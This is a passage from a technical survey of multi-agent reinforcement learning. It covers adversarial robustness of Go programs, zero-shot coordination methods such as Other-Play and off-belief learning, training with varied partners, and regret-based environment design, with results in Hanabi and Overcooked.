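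PSRO would not automatically solve the problem, because the learner searching for a best response can get stuck on one type of attack. In the nine-round loop, each adversary started from the previous one, and all of them used cyclic attacks. The gift attack came from an adversary that started from an early, non-cyclic version. Another adversary with the same starting point found a cyclic attack, so changing the starting point helps only some of the time.

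### Access and rarity

These attacks are arguably weak evidence about normal use. The adversaries needed thousands of GPU-days and unlimited access to a frozen copy of the victim's network. Without the attacks, the weakness might have stayed hidden. KataGo had been public since 2019 and had many enthusiast and professional users, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

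The objection is right that the attack was hard to find. Using it is much easier, since Pelrine needed only the game records. The attack on FineArt shows that keeping a program's code private doesn't protect it if a public program has the same weakness. The attacker does benefit from the victim no longer learning, as did the professional testers who beat DeepMind's Quake agents. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while it is under attack, but they haven't tried it.

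A rare weakness matters more when an opponent can choose the positions. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games will hardly ever see a ring, so the program's average strength is a good guide to how much to trust it. But in a match for money, the opponent can aim for a ring in every game.

The defences have at least made KataGo harder to exploit. When Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary against the defended version, each gain in win rate took more compute than it had in the original attack. They think that much more adversarial training might make the compute needed to exploit KataGo impractical, but they don't know how much training that would take.

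## Why trained partners fail with strangers, and what helps

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a lever game to show what goes wrong when self-play trains partners instead of opponents. Two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they both score 1.0 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing.

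Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, because two copies that agree on it score 1.0 every time. Chance determines which one, so agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever would have worked with any partner who reasoned the same way, since it is the only lever that stands out. But self-play doesn't lead to it, because a pair that trains together can always score slightly higher with one of the other nine.

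When an agent trains against a copy of itself, as in Go, the copy gains by attacking the agent's mistakes. A copy that plays as a partner gets more reward by accommodating the agent's habits instead, so training turns those habits into conventions.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

Suppose run A trains a policy for each of two players, $\pi_A^1$ and $\pi_A^2$, and run B does the same. Let $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ be the expected team return. The self-play score of run A is $J(\pi_A^1,\pi_A^2)$, and the cross-play score of the two runs is

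$$\text{XP}(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[J(\pi_A^1,\pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1,\pi_A^2)\Big].$$

A cross-play matrix shows the results for many runs. Each row corresponds to the run that supplied player 1 and each column to the run that supplied player 2, so the diagonal holds self-play scores and the other cells hold cross-play scores. If three runs settled on levers 2, 5 and 7 respectively, their matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

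In zero-shot coordination, designers may agree in advance on a training algorithm but not on the policies it produces. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different firms that meet on the road. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) contrasts zero-shot coordination with ad hoc teamwork, where an agent should do well with any competent partner, including one that relies on its own conventions.

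The card game Hanabi is a common test of how well trained agents play with strangers. Players cooperate to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, in order of rank, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. A player can spend one of a limited supply of tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank, and the team loses one of its three lives for each card played out of order. Because hints are scarce, players benefit from giving them extra meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which a hint of "blue" tells the partner to play the leftmost card. A partner from another training run would have no way of knowing this extra meaning.

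### Other-Play

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, prevents agents from using distinctions that a stranger could not reproduce. It starts from the game's symmetries, which are relabellings of states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, one can swap the nine equal levers in any way, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever would change the game. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, the agent maximises

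$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\Big[J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling. A pair that always pulls the same 1.0 lever gets 1/9 under this objective, because the relabelling moves the partner to a random one of the nine. A pair that pulls the 0.9 lever still gets 0.9.

The training program needs only a small change. At the start of each episode, every agent gets its own random relabelling of the game and acts in that version. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 permutations of the five colours. One agent's red may be the other's green, so a private meaning for "red" is useless.

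Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They also tested an auxiliary task in which agents learn to predict whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. For each combination they trained twelve agents with four network designs, then had every pair play 10,000 games together.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
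| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show the difference in cross-play. The prediction task helped even more than Other-Play did, though it is unrelated to symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what is known about the cards.

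Other-Play removes only the conventions that break a symmetry the designer has listed. One of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours doesn't change this rule, and the objective doesn't favour it over a rule about the fourth card. Agents with larger networks found more such strategies and did worse in cross-play. Hu and colleagues prove that if both designers use Other-Play, neither can gain by switching to another learning rule, but this doesn't guarantee that two agents will coordinate if they have learned different, equally good policies of this kind.

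### The same algorithm from different programmers

Most cross-play tests pair runs of one program that differ only in their random seed. But two firms would write separate programs, and small coding differences might lead to different conventions. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. They used independent PPO, in which each agent runs PPO by itself, as the base algorithm.

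Wolski and colleagues made 22 implementations by changing details such as the network type, the learning rate schedule, the initial weights and the discount factor, and trained eight policies with each, 176 in total. They discarded the half of the implementations that scored below 5 in self-play, since incompetent agents would fail with any partner. Among the other eleven, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 for policies from the same implementation (95 per cent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 for policies from different implementations (4.75 to 4.94). The second interval lies entirely within the first.

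This supports the usual test, at least for one algorithm in one game. But a single team wrote all 22 versions from the same code. Programmers working only from the published description might interpret it differently, for instance by choosing different symmetries.

### Off-belief learning

Conventions work because an agent draws conclusions from its partner's choices. If the partner hints "red" only when the first card is playable, the hint reveals more than a colour. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) removes such conclusions directly. The designer picks a reference policy $\pi_0$, and the agent assumes that everyone has followed $\pi_0$ up to now but will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on:

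$$\pi_1 = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\cdot \mid h_i)}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t} r_{t'} \;\Big|\; \text{all act by } \pi \text{ from } t\right]$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done, $\tau$ is the full history including the hidden cards, and $B_{\pi_0}$ is the probability of each possible history if everyone had followed $\pi_0$. In practice, a network first learns these probabilities, and the policy then trains on histories sampled from that network.

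If $\pi_0$ ignores the cards, a partner's choice of hint carries no information beyond what the rules guarantee. Three of the ten red cards in the deck are ones, so an agent that learns only that a card is red, and has seen no other red cards, should give it a 30 per cent chance of being a one, whatever its partner meant by the hint. The resulting policy is called grounded. In theory it is the same for every constant $\pi_0$, so separate training runs should produce the same policy.

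Off-belief learning needs no list of symmetries. In Hanabi, it reached about the same final self-play score as Other-Play and a significantly higher cross-play score. When paired with a program trained to imitate human players, a grounded policy also cooperated better than any earlier method.

However, a grounded agent ignores its partner's intentions even when they are obvious. People who play Hanabi usually give a hint for a reason, and a partner who takes it literally wastes tokens. Designers can partly fix this by repeating the procedure with $\pi_1$ as the new reference policy, so that the next agent reads hints as a grounded player would have meant them. They then have to agree on how many times to repeat it.

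### High-entropy training

The bonus for unpredictable play that stops cycles in rock-paper-scissors can also make partners more compatible. The agents maximise

$$J_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(r_t + \alpha \sum_i \mathcal{H}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i)\big)\Big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. A partner that often acts at random makes arbitrary signals unreliable, but a hint of "red" still identifies the red cards. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) argues that enough entropy makes policies respect the game's symmetries, and tests coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10 in two-player Hanabi. According to Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*,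 independent PPO with an unusually large bonus holds the best cross-play score between seeds in Hanabi.

Agents from such runs may work well with each other but not with other partners. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained self-play agents with entropy coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05 in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. In a kitchen where one cook must pass ingredients to the other across a counter, agents trained with one coefficient were completely incompatible with those trained with the other. High entropy seems to have led the runs to the same convention without preparing the agents to handle a different one.

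Symmetry alone can also be useless. With a very large bonus, both lever players would choose almost at random and score about 0.1.

### Training with varied partners

Another approach accepts that partners will have conventions and trains the agent with many of them. For a population $P$ of partners, the agent learns

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim P}\big[J(\pi,\pi')\big].$$

The methods differ mainly in how they build $P$. Fictitious co-play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains several self-play pairs from different seeds and saves each at the start, middle and end of training, so the partners differ in skill as well as convention. Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) rewards the population for the entropy of its average policy, $\mathcal{H}\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \pi_k\big)$. This entropy can be high even if every member is predictable,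 as long as the members do different things.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that these populations still contain too few distinct ways of doing the task. Their method creates new ones by penalising partners for entering certain states:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \alpha\, \mathbb{1}\big[s_{t+1} \in \tilde S\big]$$

The set $\tilde S$ usually contains one state, drawn from those the agents have already visited. If a cook has to avoid the left side of the counter, it learns to deliver soup by the right. In practice, the penalty grows smoothly as the partner gets closer to the blocked state. The main agent never sees the penalty or the blocked state. It trains on the original reward, half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners.

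Blocking the square next to the onions would only produce partners that can't cook. The method therefore estimates $\Delta V$, how much blocking a state lowers the expected return, and samples states to block with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \Delta V}$. During training $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1, so the partners vary widely at first and are more competent later. When $\beta$ reaches 1, a state with $\Delta V = 3$ is about a twentieth as likely to be sampled as a state with $\Delta V = 0$.

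The table gives the average returns of ten runs per method, with self-play first and cross-play second. In Spread, four agents start in the middle of a grid, and each must go to a different one of four goals. The other environments are Overcooked kitchens.

| Task | Independent PPO | Fictitious co-play | MEP | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 990 / 77 | 987 / 236 | 960 / 128 | 982 / 957 |
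| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 203 / 205 | 257 / 256 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 87 / 83 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 142 / 143 | 333 / 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 38 / 43 | 193 / 160 |

In the kitchens, fictitious co-play closes the gap between self-play and cross-play, partly by lowering the self-play score. MEP's gap on Coordination Ring is only one point, but its agents score half as much in self-play as independent PPO's do. As with the generalisation gap, the cross-play score itself is a better measure than the difference between the two scores.

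Spread is difficult for populations because there are 24 ways to assign four agents to four goals, and a handful of training runs covers only some of them. State blocking scored 957 on Spread. On Counter Circuit, its cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without the copies of itself, so both kinds of partner matter. Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each environment, which may account for some of its lead over baselines that ran with their published settings.

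### Partners that sabotage the game

A designer might instead search for difficult partners directly, as researchers did with the adversaries that beat KataGo. Go is zero-sum, so whatever hurts the victim helps the adversary, but in a cooperative game the easiest way to lower the victim's score is to refuse to cooperate. If the partner always blocks the door, every policy the victim could try earns zero, so the victim learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the partner also acts against its own interest.

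Methods that search for diverse partners have the same problem. Adversarial diversity trains $m$ pairs to do well with themselves and badly with one another:

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(J(\pi_i,\pi_i) - \frac{\lambda}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i} J(\pi_i,\pi_j)\Big)$$

Consider a game from Lauffer and colleagues in which both players receive the payoff shown.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
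| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The pairs (A, C) and (B, E) are two perfect but incompatible solutions. Each scores 1 with itself, and both cross-pairings score 0, so the objective is 2. If the first pair changes to (A, D), it scores only 0.9 with itself, but B paired with D scores −1. The objective becomes $1.9 + \lambda$, which is more than 2 whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1. However, D scores lower than C whatever the other player does, so no sensible partner would choose it, and practising with one that does is a waste of time.

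Earlier fixes were meant to stop agents from telling whether they were in self-play or cross-play. That can't help here, because the players have nothing to observe.

Lauffer and colleagues rule out D by requiring every policy to be a best response to something. If $O_i$ is agent $i$'s adversarial objective, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \text{BR}(\pi'_{-i}) \text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}.$$

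Under this constraint, a partner can still be hard to work with, but its behavior must be a best response to some possible partner. The constraint changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because an adversary that hurts its victim as much as possible is already playing a best response to that victim.

Rational Policy Gradient turns this into a training procedure. Each agent with an adversarial goal gets a manipulator, a second policy that acts as its practice partner. One update works as follows:

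1. Copy the agents and let each copy take one or more learning steps towards the highest reward with its manipulator.
2. Let the updated copies play each other and measure the adversarial objective.
3. Adjust each manipulator in the direction that would have improved that objective, by differentiating through the copies' learning steps.
4. Let each real agent take one ordinary learning step with its manipulator.

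The agents learn only to earn more reward. The manipulators pursue the adversarial goal, but they influence the agents only through what they give them to respond to, and the designer discards the manipulators after training. The agents do a small share of their practice with each other so that they don't meet as complete strangers in step 2.

In the Cramped Room kitchen, agents trained with adversarial diversity scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play. They had learned to stand in front of the plates whenever their partner came from the other pair. When Rational Policy Gradient was used with the same objective, agents scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play, which suggests that this kitchen has few truly incompatible solutions.

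The method also finds real weaknesses. One self-play agent relied on both cooks walking clockwise around Cramped Room. When its adversary walked anticlockwise, which is just as reasonable, the team's return fell from 240 to 4.6. In the kitchen with the counter, a diverse pair trained with the method worked almost perfectly with partners from every other method tested.

An agent's robustness to new partners depends on its training objective. In a game where agents score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other, self-play agents earned 0.98 with their training partner and 0.16 with a rational partner chosen to maximise their regret. In the same two tests, agents trained against such partners earned 0.93 and 0.84, and agents trained with the diversity objective earned 0.98 and 0.25.

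Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the procedure always converges to rational policies. The gradients in step 3 are also noisy and need large batches. The manipulators made diversity training about three times slower.

### Recognising the partner's convention

An agent that trains with many partners may learn a compromise that suits none of them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, gaining 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or passes for 0 points. He then learns the answer. Alice's code for matching numbers to signals is a convention, and there are 24 possible one-to-one codes.

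An ideal Bob would pass on the first three new signals and then know the whole code, scoring about 13 points with any consistent Alice. Ni and colleagues found that a single Bob trained with a large pool of Alices failed to adapt to them and used a fixed generalist policy instead.

Their remedy is to train several specialists and choose among them during play. They measure the similarity of two training pairs by dividing their cross-play score by the average of their self-play scores:

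$$s(A,B) = \frac{2\,\text{XP}(A,B)}{\text{XP}(A,A)+\text{XP}(B,B)}$$

Here $\text{XP}(A,A)$ is pair A's self-play score. If two pairs each earn 200 on their own and 20 when mixed, their similarity is 0.1. A clustering algorithm groups similar pairs, and a separate specialist learns a best response to each group. For each group, a network also learns to predict what that group's members intend to do next, such as fetch an onion or deliver a dish. A general network learns to make the same predictions across all groups from the partner's behaviour so far. During a game, the agent uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's.

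This method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven Overcooked kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. On Counter Circuit, its advantage grew as Ni and colleagues enlarged the training pool from 5 to 75 partners. Removing either the clustering or the selection made the method perform worse.

The agent has to start with a random specialist because it has not yet seen the partner act. It also has no good choice if the partner belongs to none of the groups. Ni and colleagues made the test partners the same way as the training partners, by self-play with randomly altered rewards, so the results don't show how the agent would handle a more unusual stranger.

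### Joint attention

Sometimes partners have nothing to recognise in advance and must reach an agreement on the spot. Benintendi and colleagues use a game in which two agents must pick the same one of five cards. The agents see the cards in different positions and colours, so no fixed rule works. Two strangers choosing at random match 20 per cent of the time. Other-Play correctly removes every arbitrary rule, but its agents still match only 20 per cent of the time, even in self-play. High-entropy training also fails to beat chance in cross-play.

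People in this situation would look at a card and check where the other person was looking. Benintendi and colleagues imitate this by giving each agent a map of where its partner's network directed its attention one step earlier. An additional loss trains the agent to attend to the object that its partner will attend to soon:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{e} q_t^{\,j}(e)\, \log p_t^{\,i}(e)$$

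Here $p_t^i(e)$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention on object $e$, and $q_t^j(e)$ is a target that gives more weight to objects that partner $j$ will attend to sooner. They call the method MATE and combine it with Other-Play.

MATE agents picked the same card 87 per cent of the time in self-play and 82 per cent in cross-play. Comparing them with plain Other-Play agents is not quite even, because MATE agents have an extra channel. The channel alone isn't enough, since agents that exchanged attention maps without the additional loss stayed at chance. Agents trained without Other-Play learned private rules again, scoring perfectly in self-play but at chance in cross-play.

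The gains were smaller in a harder kitchen where only one cook knows the recipe. MATE earned 132 in cross-play, compared with 125 for high-entropy training, 117 for Other-Play and 104 for independent PPO. With twelve runs per method, the difference between MATE and Other-Play is only about 1.4 standard errors.

Earlier researchers had reported a score of 47 for Other-Play in this kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues raised it to 117, mainly by centring each agent's view on itself. This helped because agents that saw a fixed map had developed conventions about places, and relabelling the ingredients had not removed them.

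MATE needs an object detector during training and requires both partners to share their attention maps. A human partner has no attention map to share, and Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with AI partners.

### When ordinary training generalises

*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) reports a case in which independent PPO coped with a new teammate without any of these remedies. Two drones chase moving targets, and two observers help them see targets beyond their own range. In each test episode, LeRoy and Kolb replaced one agent's policy with one trained by a different algorithm. The average reward was 125 with the original team and 129 with the newcomer. Agents that had trained with a rotating set of teammates from three algorithms earned 153 and 175 respectively, after three times as many training steps in total.

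The standard deviations, between 142 and 180, are all larger than the corresponding averages. LeRoy and Kolb found no significant difference between the two methods, but with so much noise they could have missed a useful improvement. Most teammates were also still familiar. The data do suggest that independent PPO did not collapse as it does in Hanabi-like tasks.

LeRoy and Kolb argue that teammates who keep changing during training prevent the agent from settling into conventions that work only with particular partners. This can't be the whole reason, because independent PPO also has changing teammates in Overcooked, yet its return on Coordination Ring fell from 287 to 41.

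The task is a more likely explanation. In Kang and colleagues' results, independent PPO kept 74 per cent of its self-play return when paired with strangers in Cramped Room, but 20 per cent in Counter Circuit, 14 per cent in Coordination Ring and 5 per cent in Forced Coordination. The algorithm was the same each time, but the layouts differ in how many good solutions they have, whether those solutions clash, and whether a pair can recover after a clash. In Forced Coordination, a cook who waits for onions at the wrong part of the counter gets none. The drones and observers, by contrast, have different abilities, which already settle who does what, and an observer that finds a target is useful to any drone. Because the targets move at random, the agents also have to react to what they see instead of following a rehearsed route.

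Hidden information makes conventions more valuable, as in Hanabi, where a hint can carry a secret meaning. Memory may matter too. Lauffer and colleagues found that high-entropy self-play agents agreed surprisingly well in a smaller Hanabi with three or four colours. They suspect this happened because their agents had no memory or because the game was simpler.

The lever game could be used to test how the number of solutions affects cross-play. If one lever paid 1.0 and the other nine paid 0.9, all agents that found the best lever in self-play would pull the same one, and their cross-play scores would equal their self-play scores.

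### Human partners

Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two programs, without telling them how either worked. One program had trained with Other-Play and the prediction task, and the other was a leading self-play agent. They used each deck twice, once with each program, and a different person played each time.

People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play program and 85 per cent with the self-play program. The Other-Play program did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The players knew the game but weren't experts, and each played only one game with each program.

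Cross-play gave little sign of how badly the self-play program would do with people. The program scored 20.99 on average with agents from other seeds, close to the 22.07 of the Other-Play group, though those agents also differed in network design. Separate runs of the same program can share habits that no human has.

Kang and colleagues tested state blocking with 40 people in 60-second games of Overcooked, without telling them which method had trained their partner. The state-blocking agents had the highest average score in all five kitchens, the fewest collisions with people per delivery and the best ratings for smooth cooperation. All methods scored lower with people than with other programs, partly because some participants had little experience of the game. The agents had trained in the same five kitchens, so only their human partners were new.

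## Training across many environments and co-players

An agent that has learned to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in one environment can fail in another. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents on single Overcooked layouts using fictitious co-play and E3T, two methods that vary the partner. E3T is a form of self-play in which the partner acts partly at random and the agent learns to predict its moves. Agents trained with either method scored zero every time on 100 new layouts.

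If the kitchen layout never changes, a rule about objects, such as "fetch an onion," earns the same reward as a rule about places, such as "walk to the third square from the left and press the button." Training with more partners doesn't make the rewards differ, because it changes who gets in the way but leaves the onions in the same place.

The same thing happens in a small grid game where two agents start on opposite sides and earn points while they stand on different green squares. Self-play agents settle on a convention, such as red going up and blue going down, and fail with partners from other training runs. Agents trained with fictitious co-play do better, perhaps because they learn to take whichever square the partner leaves free, but they fail once the squares move.

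### Random variation

The simplest remedy is domain randomisation, which draws a new environment at random for each episode. The environment has free parameters $\theta$, such as the positions of walls and objects, and each setting of $\theta$ is called a level. The agent maximises its average return over levels. The hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag agents trained this way on random maps.

Randomly generated levels are easy to produce but often wasteful. One generator for a laser tag game picks a square grid with sides of 5 to 15 cells and covers up to half of it with walls. Some of its levels wall the players off from each other, so nobody can score. Other levels may be too easy to teach anything. If one level in 1,000 requires a skill the agent lacks, the agent loses at most 0.1 per cent of its average return by never learning it.

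### Environment design as a game

Unsupervised environment design, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the random draw with a designer, a program that chooses levels for the learner. A designer that tried to minimise the learner's return would choose levels that nobody can solve. Dennis and colleagues' designer looks for high regret instead:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V_\theta(\pi') - V_\theta(\pi)$$

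Here $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. A maze the learner always solves and a maze with no exit both have zero regret, because no other policy would do better in either. If the best policy earns 0.9 in some maze and the learner earns 0.2, the regret is 0.7, so the designer chooses that maze over the other two.

The learner tries to make its highest regret as low as possible:

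$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\,\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)$$

If the designer and the learner reach a Nash equilibrium, the learner has a minimax regret policy, but two neural networks in training are not guaranteed to reach that equilibrium.

The designer also needs to know the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist:

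1. The designer builds a level.
2. The learner and the antagonist each play it.
3. The antagonist's return minus the learner's return serves as the regret estimate.
4. The designer and the antagonist train to raise this estimate, and the learner trains to lower it.

The designer gains most from levels that the antagonist can solve and the learner cannot, so the levels should get harder as the learner improves. But the antagonist may fail too, which can make the estimated regret too low. If the best possible return is 1 and both agents get 0.3, the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 0.7.

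Prioritised level replay doesn't use a designer network. Its robust version, from 2021, sometimes draws random levels, estimates the learner's regret on them and stores those with the highest estimates, without training the learner. Otherwise, it trains the learner on stored levels and updates their estimates. It is also more likely to replay levels it hasn't used recently, because their estimates may be out of date. Plain replay can only reuse levels that the random generator has already produced. A later method, ACCEL, makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited levels that have high regret.

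Replay methods usually estimate regret from the learner's own experience. One estimate is the learner's highest return so far on a level minus its current average return there. If it once earned 1 and now averages 0.4, the estimate is 0.6. If it has never solved the level, the estimate is 0, however much it could still learn there. Another estimate, positive value loss, measures how far returns exceed the critic's predictions and ignores returns that fall short. If the learner always does badly and the critic correctly predicts this, that estimate is also 0.

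### Choosing the level and the opponent together

XLand, a 2021 DeepMind project, was an early attempt to vary almost everything at once. It trained general agents on many generated tasks, in many generated worlds that they shared with other players. The program sampled tasks at random and kept those that passed hand-written tests of whether they suited the agent's current ability. It also trained a population of agents to tune the selection settings, which takes a lot of computing.

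*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the hand-written tests with regret and applied it to pairs of an environment and an opponent. The table shows why the pair matters by giving a learner's regret in environments A and B against opponents X and Y.

| | Opponent X | Opponent Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Environment A** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Environment B** | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
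| **Average** | 0.7 | 0.25 | |

A designer that chooses the environment and the opponent separately, each by its average regret, picks environment A and opponent X, a pairing with a regret of 0.5. It misses the pairing of environment B with X, which has a regret of 0.9. Environment B might be a maze of long corridors, which is deadly when the opponent shoots from a distance but harmless when the opponent hides.

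MAESTRO, the method, keeps a population of frozen past copies of the learner as opponents, and each opponent has its own store of high-regret levels. Each episode goes as follows:

1. MAESTRO finds the opponent whose store contains the highest regret of all and gives it most of the probability. With eight opponents and a setting of $\lambda = 0.2$, this opponent gets 82.5 per cent and each of the others 2.5 per cent.
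2. It then either replays a level from that opponent's store or draws a new one at random.
3. The learner plays, but trains only if the level came from the store.
4. MAESTRO estimates the regret and updates the store.

It periodically adds a frozen copy of the current learner to the population. If the opponents kept learning, regret estimates against them would soon become wrong. MADRID, the search for TiZero's mistakes, also looks for regret over pairs of a situation and an opponent, but after training.

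Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in laser tag and in a two-car racing game. They compared it with six methods, which each combined random levels or level replay with self-play, fictitious self-play or prioritised fictitious self-play. The agents then competed on 13 laser tag levels designed by people and 21 Formula 1 tracks, none of which had appeared in training. MAESTRO's agents had the highest average return in both games. On four laser tag levels and three tracks, they also beat specialists that had trained on the test level or track itself for the same number of updates.

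The changes in the training levels fit the argument for choosing pairs. In laser tag, the mazes first became larger and denser. When stronger opponents joined the population, the mazes shrank again but kept their walls, so the players met sooner and more often.

The theory covers two-player zero-sum games. If training reaches an equilibrium and both players see the full state, the learner plays a Nash equilibrium in every level that the designer still uses. If the learner sees only part of the state, it plays its side of an equilibrium in a game where the opponent knows the level and the learner doesn't. Samvelyan and colleagues leave open when training converges. The theory doesn't cover the racing game, which isn't zero-sum because the second car to reach a piece of track still earns half as much as the first. The test opponents came from rival training methods, and none was trained to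 beat the finished agent, as the adversaries that exposed KataGo's weakness were.

### Regret in cooperative games

The same method has done badly in cooperative play. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) adapted MAESTRO to Overcooked, training on 6,000 random kitchens and testing on five new ones. In cross-play, MAESTRO and level replay did worse than training on randomly chosen kitchens. The paper's own version, which chooses the partner and kitchen with the lowest return, did better than all three. With 20 human players, it scored highest in four of the five kitchens, but not in the hardest.

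You et al. conclude that regret doesn't suit cooperation because it ignores how well the agents coordinate, but their experiment doesn't establish this. With a fixed partner, regret is the difference between the best score anyone could get with that partner and the score the agent gets, which is a sensible measure of poor coordination. But their baselines estimated regret by positive value loss, and MAESTRO's stores filled up with easy kitchens. True regret would be low in an easy kitchen that the agent had mastered, so the estimate may be at fault. You et al. acknowledge that choosing by low return can also select pairs that are too hard to learn from.

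### One partner and many kitchens

Jha and colleagues varied the environment rather than the partners. Their agents trained by ordinary self-play in a new kitchen every episode, a method they call cross-environment cooperation (CEC). The generator takes the walls of one of the five standard Overcooked kitchens, places onions, plates, pots and delivery points at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It ensures that the cooks can reach what they need, and it can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps.

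CEC agents had never trained in the five standard kitchens, yet they scored higher there in cross-play than agents trained in them with fictitious co-play or E3T. They also coped with the 100 new kitchens. However, the wall plans had appeared in training, and only the arrangement of objects was new.

Training in more kitchens can also help an agent work with new partners. A convention like "red goes up" stops working when the goal may be anywhere, much as private colour signals do under Other-Play. The agent has to rely on rules about objects instead, and a stranger is more likely to follow the same rules. On the fixed version of the grid game, CEC agents from different runs earned 0.93 of the maximum reward, compared with 0.955 for a perfect pair.

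But some conventions work in every environment. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares to the grid game, so the agents could earn the reward by splitting up over either the green squares or the pink ones. "Always choose pink" works wherever the squares are, so moving them doesn't discourage it. CEC's cross-play score fell to 0.40, which was still better than fictitious co-play (0.25) and self-play (0.08).

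Eighty people played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. They scored higher with CEC agents than with agents from fictitious co-play, but lower than with E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens. But they rated CEC agents as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T agents, and CEC agents bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to a person with a poor plan will score lower than one that sticks to its own plan.

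Specialising had a price. Another 100 million steps in a single kitchen improved cross-play there, but lowered scores in the 100 new kitchens.

The first attempt to vary both environments and partners failed. When Jha and colleagues trained CEC with E3T's partly random partner, the cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They think learning with both a partly random partner and changing kitchens requires a larger network or longer training.

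### Many partners and many kitchens

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the combination work by splitting it into two stages, a method called cross-environment co-play (CECP). They first built a partner population as in fictitious co-play, but from six CEC agents. They then trained a new agent with these partners, again in a new kitchen every episode.

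The new agent also learns to predict the next state. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\,\pi_p}\big[S(\pi_c,\pi_p;m)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z_t, a_t)\big]$$

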